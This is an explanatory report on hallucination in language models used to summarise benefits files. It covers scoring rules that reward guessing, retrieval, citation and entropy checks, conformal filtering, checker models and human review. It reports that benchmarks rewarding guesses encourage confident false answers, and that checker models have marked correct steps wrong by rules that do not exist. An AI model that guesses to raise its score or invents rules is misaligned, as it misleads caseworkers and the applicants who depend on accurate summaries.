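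Almost everything that matters in a benefits file is an arbitrary fact. For example, the reason one woman's job ended probably appears nowhere in the training text, so the model can get it only from the file. If the software cannot read the scanned letter from her employer, the model has no more information about that reason than it had about Kalai's birthday, even though it was trained on thousands of sentences about people who resigned.

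Some errors occur even when no fact is missing. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can remove this kind of error, but they cannot supply facts they were never given.

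### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give that answer no credit. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

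When a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If two models know the same facts but one guesses when unsure and the other abstains, the one that guesses will score higher, although most people would rather have the one that abstains summarise their file.

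The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's probability of being right is c, the expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if c is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 (the 2025 paper gives 2, which is a mistake), and 0.9 means 9. With a threshold of 0, errors carry no penalty, so guessing is always the better choice.

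Suppose the model is 70% confident that an applicant resigned. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering "resigned" has an expected score of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 and the model should abstain.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that such tests make hallucinations persist is harder to establish. It depends on how strongly leaderboards influence what developers train for, which the paper does not test. The claim is plausible, since companies advertise these scores. A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is accurate, because a model that assigns 95% confidence to a falsehood will state it at any of these thresholds.

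Some evaluators have started to change their scoring. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason for launching a test that penalises wrong answers. That test accounts for 15% of a model's score in the current version of the firm's main index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two thirds of this share rewards accuracy and one third rewards avoiding wrong guesses.

### Must every system hallucinate?

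Kalai and colleagues argue that these bounds do not mean every language model must hallucinate. They describe a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is not calibrated in the sense the bound requires. The bound therefore leaves a choice between calibration to the training text and freedom from error, and a benefits office has no obligation to prefer calibration.

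Formal proofs that hallucination is unavoidable rest on similar conditions. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the forerunner of the 2025 paper, covers calibrated models that generate text without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) points out that its framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

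Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) takes a different approach, based on the theory of computation. It numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answers so that the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

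The argument shows that each model fails on some question, but not that anyone will ask it. Suzuki and colleagues accept that hallucinations are inevitable in this sense but argue that developers can make them "statistically negligible". *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) ties inevitability to an open world, where new cases may not resemble the training data. That assumption is realistic for a benefits office, which can receive an unusual file any day, so a low error rate on past files does not guarantee a low rate on new ones.

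The other reply is that a model can abstain. Xu and colleagues count any answer other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know", which is not a false statement in ordinary use. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can avoid all hallucinations by abstaining on every question, so the issue is how many questions it can answer without error. The paper shows that this coverage has limits too. For some pairs of question classes, one with the answer yes and the other with the answer no, any program that always returns an answer or an abstention must abstain on some questions or get some wrong.

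So a general model that answers everything will sometimes be wrong, but a system that may decline to answer can avoid such errors. A provider whose software invents reasons why a job ended cannot excuse itself by citing these theorems, because the software could have displayed "reason not found". Its legitimate defence is that software that displays this message too often saves the caseworker no time.

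### What a hallucination rate divides by what

Published hallucination rates are fractions with different denominators. The headline figures from Artificial Analysis' test, for example, are easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models answer in their own words without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

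Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a smaller denominator:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get right and usually abstained on the rest, not that 59% of all its answers were false.

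In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, which is 4.6% of all questions, or about one in 22.

The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which can be used to calculate the missing figures for two other models. The table is approximate because the published figures are rounded, and its last column ignores partial answers.

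| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57% | 79% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and so has fewer left to get wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Fable in accuracy, so it probably answered between 65% and 79% of questions correctly. If so, it answered 12% to 21% of all questions wrong.

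Which model is best depends on how bad an error is compared with a missing answer. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. By this score, Fable is first of the four models with 67 and Argon is last with 46. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with 16, Fable with about −29 and Opus with −90. This comparison is a little unfair, because the models had no instructions about the larger penalty and might have abstained more with them. But an office that considers one false resignation worse than nine missing answers should not choose its model by the net score.

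The rates also change with the test and the settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate as 15% in September. A month later, after the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy, the rate was 4%, although accuracy had barely changed. Carbon's rate is 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium effort.

Developers' own figures can differ widely from those of outside testers. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model, down from 92% for its predecessor. Both companies may have measured correctly, since they used different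 tests. A benefits office would therefore learn almost nothing from a provider's manual that listed "2% hallucinations" without naming the test and the denominator.

### Tests based on documents

AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers. Evidence on how faithfully models summarize sources is thinner and harder to compare. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, included 21 sources, but only five were empirical studies or evaluations of models. They differed so much in definitions, settings and measures that the reviewers did not combine the results into one rate.

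Voronoi, a data visualisation site, reports that the European Broadcasting Union found AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. Misrepresentation is broader than hallucination, and the figure dates from 2025, before the current models.

GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, is closer to office work. Models have to combine evidence from 100 long professional documents, including tables, footnotes and exclusions, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for marking the answers. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of tasks. An omission or a faulty calculation also fails a task, so the failed answers did not necessarily all contain hallucinations. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, so a model that met each one 92% of the time would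 pass only about a third of the tasks if its failures were independent.

In law, the Harvey LAB-AA benchmark comes nearest to what a regulator would want. It sets 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice and checks the finished work against the source documents. Work that meets every other criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This rule has the same rationale as a heavy penalty for errors, and it suits legal work because one invented quotation can discredit a brief. A comparable medical benchmark, MLCR-AA, tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented patient records for insurance and healthcare claims.

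### Why a benchmark cannot certify the benefits software

The provider of the benefits software will have to declare the accuracy of its own system under Article 15 of the AI Act. The underlying model's AA-Omniscience score, which the provider might be tempted to quote, measures how the model answers factual questions from memory, not how accurately it handles an applicant's documents. A model may decline to give a chemical constant it can't recall yet still fill a gap in an applicant's work history, or guess freely in a quiz yet copy a letter accurately when given the text. Somebody would have to test whether models that guess more in quizzes also invent more when working from documents.

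A benchmark also tests a model, while the office uses a product that scans documents, selects pages, adds instructions and may run the model at a cheaper setting. A false resignation could start with a page that the scanner missed. Artificial Analysis' index is mainly in English, and the firm warns that it "may not apply directly to every use case".

Even benchmarks that use similar material leave out local detail. In one from Artificial Analysis, models extract facts and make decisions using 1,500 CVs, receipts, invoices and research papers. This is much closer to the benefits office's work than a quiz is, but it does not show how often the software confuses a dismissal with a resignation in the office's own forms. Progress on one measure also does not ensure progress on another. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model related to Astra, was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts when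 answering questions about software code.

Benchmarks are still useful for choosing which models to try. After that, the provider needs to test on real or realistic files, including some that lack the fact in question, because a model is more likely to guess on those. If 200 test files give no reason for the end of the job, and the software makes one up in 10 of those files, the hallucination rate on them is 5%. If one in ten of the office's 20,000 files a year has the same gap, the rate across all files is only 0.5%, but 100 applicants a year will have a made-up reason in their summaries.

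## Technical controls on hallucination and what they miss

A provider whose software generates false reasons why a job ended can add controls around the model. It can retrieve better documents, check citations, withhold uncertain answers, delete doubtful claims or have a second model check the text. Each of these controls has reduced or caught false output in tests, but with drawbacks such as unanswered questions, delay or lost detail. Most of them check only the model's output, so they cannot detect that a summary has left out the employer's letter.

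### Retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, either by shared words or by similar meaning. It then gives the best matches to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In the benefits office, the collection would be the applicant's file and perhaps the benefit rules.

Some vendors of legal research tools used to present retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) tested three such tools on 202 questions in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading answers to more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool did so for one in three. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, which left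 it fewer chances to be wrong. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, so retrieval reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it.

These rates are out of date because both the products and the models have changed. The causes of the errors are still useful to know, since different causes need different remedies.

The software sometimes retrieved the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that looks similar. Magesh and colleagues found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's.

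In other cases, the software found the right document and the model misread it. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. A better search engine would not have prevented reasoning errors like this, which contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's.

An answer can also omit the decisive passage. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a case about it, but did not mention that the court had struck the law down in that case. A benefits summary would have the same flaw if it gave the applicant's last day of work from the employer's letter but left out the sentence about the closure.

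The problem persists in a newer test of legal retrieval. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) evaluates combinations of two search methods and four language models on 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code. The best system, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20% of its GDPR answers and 8% of its civil code answers. The worst systems, which used a small Llama model, did so in nearly half. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

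The best system's errors would be hard for a reader to spot. Its GDPR answers averaged about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported. Of the 30 faulty answers, 15 had just one unsupported claim. Das and colleagues also count contradictions separately, but for several systems that count is higher than the total that should include it, so it is difficult to rely on.

In their results, the effect of the search method also depended on the model. With a search by meaning instead of keywords, GPT-5's rate on the GDPR questions rose from 20% to 36%, while GPT-4's fell from 31% to 20%. A provider should therefore choose the search method and the model together, and has to test the combination it sells.

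On a separate set of questions written by legal experts, Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates when the question contained a false assumption. "Why did she resign?" is such a question if the applicant never resigned. The benefits software should ask "How did her employment end?" instead.

Fetching the wrong document can be worse than fetching nothing. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) had an older model write reports on 100 chest X-rays. Fetching reports from similar patients raised its clinical accuracy score from 0.20 to 0.40, but fetching reports from clinically mismatched patients cut it to 0.04. The model tended to copy what was fetched. Even with relevant reports, 95% of its output contained an eight-word run found in the fetched text but not in the correct report. If a clerk had put another woman's resignation letter in the applicant's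 file, a model that copies like this would probably report that the applicant resigned.

Researchers disagree about which failure is now most common. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), models answering medical questions overrode the fetched evidence with what they had learned in training in 28.4% of the cases examined, while the evidence itself failed in only 7.0%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial products, attributes more of the failures to fetched text that is related to the question but does not settle it. Which failure is more common probably depends on the task. Training data includes a great deal about medicine, which models can use in place of the fetched text, but nothing about most benefits applicants, so insufficient evidence is likely to be the bigger danger for the office.

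*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of insufficient evidence. A user asked how much a company had raised in December 2018. The fetched text covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the system answered that the company had raised nothing. It should have answered that it did not have enough information. The same mistake would occur in a benefits summary if the software failed to fetch the employer's letter and the model wrote that there was no sign of a closure.

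One of the commercial products often declined to answer when its search found nothing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* counts 289 questions that the product declined, excluding those that were deliberately unanswerable. The search had returned no sources for 258 of the 289. This safeguard is less useful in a benefits office, because a search of a 60-page file will nearly always return something.

In the same test, retrieval raised the median response time from 3 seconds to between 7 and 12 seconds. That delay hardly matters to a caseworker who needs 25 minutes to read a file. The loss of detail matters more, because the model never receives the pages that the search leaves out. If the files are short enough, the office can avoid this loss by giving the model every page, though the model can still misread or omit information in them.

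### Citation checking

A citation check can test whether the source exists or whether it supports the claim. Software can test existence by looking up each reference in a database and comparing the title, authors and date. A person or another model has to read the source alongside the claim to test support.

Checking whether a cited source exists is the easier task, although a simple search can miss small errors. *CiteAudit* (2026) describes a case in which a citation pointed to a real paper but slightly changed its title. Several other systems accepted the citation, while a tool that compared each field with the original record reported the mismatch. Such tools are well suited to catching the invented cases that lawyers have cited in court filings. They would do little for the benefits office, where a reference to page 14 of the file almost always points to a real page.

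A real source often fails to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and used two language models to judge whether the real papers they cited supported the text. One judge rated only 41% of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 real citations as fully supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it, and 13% as citing the wrong paper. Across all the agents tested, the two judges put the share of wrong papers at 16% and 11%. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so the full text of some of these papers may support the claim. A check that only confirmed that the cited papers exist would have passed all of them.

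The legal AI system in *GANDR* (2026) uses both kinds of check. A fixed program tests whether each citation leads to a real source and has the right format. A language model then splits the answer into single claims and labels each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Two people with legal training labelled 148 of these claims without seeing the model's verdicts. The comparison suggested that a flag reliably indicates a problem, but the specific label is only advisory. This is enough for a caseworker, who can check the page herself once she knows which sentence is doubtful.

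Support checks can miss errors. If the software drops a claim when it splits up the text, that claim is never checked. A claim of absence, such as "the file contains no explanation for the end of her employment", has no page to cite, so the checker needs the whole file. A false claim can also pass because it matches a source that is wrong, such as a record in which a clerk typed the wrong date.

Claims without citations are another gap. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases after the model had written the sentence. If so, readers could not check the claims most likely to be false. The benefits software should therefore require a page reference for every factual sentence and flag any that lacks one.

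That rule would remove some useful detail. For example, "She earned €9,400 in the past six months" may be the correct total of six payslips, but a strict checker would reject it because none of them contains that figure. Looking up a reference takes almost no time, but judging whether it supports a claim requires either another model run for each claim or a person's attention.

### Semantic entropy

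Retrieval and citation checks both need a source to work with. Semantic entropy needs only the model's own answers. When a model has no information about a fact, it tends to answer differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this tendency into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

1. Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words. They used ten answers for short questions.
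2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "She resigned" and "She quit her job" belong together.
3. Software measures how widely the answers spread over the groups.

In its simplest version, the measure is

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose the benefits software asks ten times how the applicant's job ended. Five answers say that she resigned, three that the employer closed and two that it dismissed her. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If all ten answers differed in meaning, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten agreed, it would be 0. The provider sets a threshold, and the software withholds or flags any answer above it.

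Grouping answers by meaning is the important step, because otherwise ten wordings of one fact would look like uncertainty. For longer texts, the method splits the text into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples answers to those questions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with open models that are now several years old. Its average score was 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. A method that measured variation in wording instead of meaning scored 0.69.

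These tests are less informative for the benefits office than they seem. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because models given those passages made too few errors to study. The office's model is given the file, so its errors may be of a different kind.

#### Why a consistent falsehood escapes

Suppose the scanner misses the page of the employer's letter that explains the closure. The remaining page gives only the applicant's last day of work, and the model interprets it as a resignation in all ten answers. The answers therefore form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, as it would be if she had resigned. The method measures whether the answers agree but doesn't compare them with the letter. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not help with systematic errors.

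Such errors are not rare. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that small models could repeatedly answer correctly, then changed the setting slightly, for instance by having a child ask for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those were still above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy was one of the study's three measures of certainty.

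The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may make the problem worse. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so their spread could not separate right answers from wrong ones. In a separate comparison, this happened on 1% of questions with the raw version of one model and 28.5% with its assistant version. The effect was much smaller in other model families, so a provider should measure it for the model it uses.

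Agreement between sampled answers is also misleading after a first mistake. Once a model has falsely written "she resigned", a made-up reason for resigning becomes the natural continuation. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, although the claims that followed were nearly four times as common. The experiment used small open models. The paper's title overstates the case against the larger ones, which made fewer false claims overall in most of the tests, although their accuracy fell more sharply as an answer went on.

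#### The price of declining to answer

A system that withholds uncertain answers also withholds some correct ones. Liu tested this on school mathematics problems with a measure of uncertainty that takes less computation, the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token. Answering everything gave 84.4% accuracy, and answering only the more certain half gave 93.2%. For 1,000 questions, answering only that half cuts wrong answers from 156 to 34 but also cuts correct answers from 844 to 466, a loss of about three correct answers for every error avoided.

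That may be a good trade-off for the reason a job ended, where an error can leave someone without income and the caseworker can look up a missing answer, but it is a poor one for routine details such as a postcode.

Declining to answer can also make a system look more reliable than it is. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented the names of software packages. GPT-5.4-mini declined 31.5% of the requests, and 2.15% of its responses contained an invented package, the lowest share of the five models. But 5.02% of the packages it named were invented, which was the highest share. A provider that declares a low error rate should therefore also declare how often its system gives no answer.

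Semantic entropy also takes more computing, since the model has to generate ten answers instead of one and another model has to compare them. The model can generate the ten answers at the same time, so the computing bill may increase more than the response time.

### Conformal filtering

Unlike the controls described so far, conformal methods guarantee a particular error rate, which the user chooses. They delete a text's least certain claims until the remaining text meets that rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this approach in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

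Suppose the benefits office accepts a false claim in at most 10% of summaries. It would proceed as follows:

1. The office takes 99 past files and has the model summarise them. Software splits each summary into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often the claim reappears when the model writes the summary again.
2. Caseworkers check every claim against the file and mark it true or false.
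3. For each summary, software finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. If the most confident false claim scores 0.6, the cut-off is just above 0.6.
4. Software sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th.
5. In every new summary, software deletes the claims that score below this cut-off.

The general rule for step 4 is to take the cut-off at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of checked files and α is the accepted error rate. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

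The proof ranks the new file with the 99 old ones by the cut-off each would need for the filter to remove all its false claims. If the new file is the same sort as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of them, the cut-off it needs is no higher than the one the office uses, so the filter removes all its false claims. This holds regardless of how the language model works or how good the confidence scores are, though bad scores make the filter delete more.

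The method reaches its targets in tests. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write 50 short biographies. Filtering raised the share with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, but removed around half of all claims.

Stricter targets remove more of an answer's content. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied a 90% target to answers to medical questions. With the original kind of confidence score, 24% of the claims remained, and with an improved score, 39% did. In their example, an answer about the shingles vaccine lost nearly all its content at the 90% target but kept almost everything at 63%.

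An empty text contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had sufficient reference text. They recommend also measuring how often the filtered text still contains enough information to answer the question. For the benefits office, that would mean counting the summaries that still give the reason the job ended.

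#### An average, not a promise to each applicant

The 90% applies to the whole stream of files, not to any one applicant. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants have typed files and 100 have handwritten ones. If 95% of the summaries of typed files and 45% of the summaries of handwritten files are free of false claims, the total is 855 + 45 = 900, and the office has met its target. But 55 of the 100 applicants with handwritten files have at least one false claim in their summaries.

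Cherian and colleagues found that filtered biographies were much less reliable for people who were probably under-represented in the model's training text. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a filter calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks met its target for the two topics together but not for each separately.

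*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that, without strong assumptions, no method can use a limited number of examples to guarantee an exact error rate for each individual case. The office can get a guarantee for groups that it defines in advance, such as handwritten files, but it needs enough checked files from each group, and the harder groups will lose more detail. Cherian and colleagues suggest keeping most of the text and giving a calibrated probability, which varies from case to case, that it contains no false claims. A caseworker might then see a probability of 85% for one summary and only 55% for another.

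The guarantee also requires new files to resemble the ones the office used for calibration. Chen and colleagues found that it failed when the questions changed or when misleading material appeared alongside the reference text. A new application form or a wave of claims after a factory closure could also make it fail, and the software would keep displaying the old percentage until the office checked a new set of files.

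Even when everything works as intended, a 10% error rate allows false claims in up to 2,000 of the office's 20,000 summaries a year. The filter can also delete a true sentence about the employer's closure because the model assigned it low confidence, so a correct summary loses the decisive fact. Marking the deletion, for example with "one statement removed: reason for leaving", would at least show the caseworker where to look.

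### A second model as checker

A provider can also have another model check the finished summary against the file for unsupported claims. The checker's catch rate is the share of actual errors it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags.

*HalluPeer* (2026) reports detection and false alarm rates for hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers. Experts had found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 real reviews. A model based on Qwen3-32B and trained for the task caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, given instructions but no special training, caught 17 and flagged 0.3% of the sound reviews.

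Because hallucinations were rare, the false alarm rate greatly affected the share of flags that were right. The trained model flagged 272 reviews, but only 20 of those flags, about one in 14, were right. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged about 20 reviews, and 17 of those flags were right. The test included only 20 hallucinations, so the catch rates are uncertain. A checker that catches all 20 could still miss about 14% in the long run.

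Suppose 200 of the benefits office's 20,000 yearly summaries contain a false reason for the end of a job, and the same rates apply. The trained model would catch all 200 but raise nearly 4,400 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 would miss 30 and raise about 60 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, caseworkers would spend about 365 hours on the trained model's false alarms and five hours on those from Claude Opus 4.7. The trained model may still be the better choice if a more precise checker screens its flags before they reach a person.

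Some checkers that need little computing power fail on realistic errors. One kind converts the source and the answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and flags answers that are too far from the source. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), this method separated true and false answers perfectly on one set of questions, but on a set with more plausible hallucinations its false alarm rate was 100%. "She resigned on 3 May" and "Her employer closed on 3 May" are about the same subject and share most of their words, so a similarity measure is poorly suited to telling them apart.

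Small models that test whether a source implies a claim are more promising. Chen and colleagues found that these models matched or beat large language models at scoring claims, using less than a hundredth of the computing. The computing required is therefore not a reason to leave out a check altogether.

#### Shared errors

A second checker adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 15% of false claims and their misses are independent, only about 2% of false claims (0.15 × 0.15) will get past both. But if the second misses nine out of ten of the claims that the first misses, 13.5% will get past both, and the office pays for two checkers to get almost the same result as with one.

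*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This was more common for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. Using a checker from a different developer should therefore help, but the benefit may shrink as models become more accurate.

Using a different type of model as the checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make judgements, on tasks where human raters had applied a marking scheme. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, and using the two types in sequence brought only small gains. This is only indirect evidence about hallucinations, because the models were marking against a scheme rather than checking facts, and some of the disagreement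 with the raters may have come from the raters themselves.

The most useful difference between two checkers may be the source each works from. If the summariser and the checker both work from the same faulty scan, both will miss the employer's letter, even if different developers built them. A checker that works from a separate scan, or from the employment dates in a tax database, can catch errors that rereading the first scan would not reveal. The provider can also measure how much the checkers' errors overlap by planting false sentences and counting those that every checker misses.

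### Errors that build up over many steps

An AI agent does more than write one summary. It might sort an applicant's documents, read each one, extract the dates, look up the rules, calculate the benefit and draft a letter. Small error rates compound over these steps, as they do over the 40 statements of a summary. If each of 20 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is

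0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

At 99% accuracy per step, nearly one in five 20-step cases would contain an error. With 100 steps, only 37% of cases would be free of errors. Raising accuracy to 99.9% per step would leave 98% of 20-step cases free of errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses that a small gain in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks.

Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that accuracy changes during a task and that models sometimes correct their mistakes. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent errors "a useful null model", but finds that long tasks tend to go either well or very badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. For the benefits office, this would mean fewer faulty cases than the formula gives, but more errors in each.

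Cases go badly wrong partly because later steps reuse earlier results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake stays in an agent's notes and produces output that is consistent but wrong. Suppose the agent wrongly records "resigned" at an early step. It then looks up the penalty for leaving work voluntarily, calculates the reduced payment, and writes a letter explaining the reduction. A checker that compares the letter with the agent's notes will find no error.

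Retrieval can make this worse. *SoK* (2026) points out that an agent may base its next search on a hallucinated claim. An agent that has wrongly recorded a resignation will search for rules about resignations, and the passages it finds will seem to confirm the claim.

Checking only at the end also becomes harder as tasks get longer. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models as checkers of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of tasks, the models were worse at judging single steps and much worse at finding the first error. They tended to miss small factual mistakes in long texts and sometimes marked correct steps as wrong based on rules that did not exist.

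The provider can instead check each result against the original documents before the next step uses it. If a checker catches 85% of the errors at each step and the agent corrects them, the chance that a step ends up right rises from 99% to 99.85%. The chance that all 20 steps end up right rises from 82% to 97%, again assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

False alarms also add up. If the checker wrongly stops 0.3% of correct steps, about 6% of 20-step cases will be stopped needlessly at least once. At the 22.1% false-alarm rate of the trained model in *HalluPeer*, more than 99% would be. The provider can limit the delay by checking only the steps that decide eligibility, such as recording why the job ended, and letting the agent sort the payslips unchecked.

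## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The caseworker has to find any false sentences that the technical controls miss. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine, and much of it concerns older kinds of AI.

### The knee scan experiment

In a randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, with a 14-day break in between. They had to say whether a ligament had ruptured. The scans came from Peking University Third Hospital. The order of the two conditions was random, so practice could not favour either. The AI was an image classifier that gave a diagnosis and a confidence level but wrote no text.

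The clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. They still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings with the AI. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, a clinician who had been right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these mistakes to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the mistakes clinicians still made with the AI's help. Without the AI, the same clinicians made about 1,000 mistakes. The AI corrected the clinicians 833 times and misled them 132 times.

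The readings in which the AI was wrong, about 9% of the total, are more useful for judging human review. Clinicians gave the right diagnosis in about two thirds of them. Having a clinician make the final decision reduced the overall error rate from about 9% to 3.6%. Although the experiment is known for showing automation bias, it is also good evidence that human review can work.

Less experienced clinicians gained the most from the AI but were also misled the most. Orthopaedic doctors without special training in sports medicine made an average of 4.5 errors each by following the AI, compared with 1.6 for the experts. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought that the AI had misled them. A benefits office should therefore not put much weight on what its caseworkers say about whether they rely too much on the summaries.

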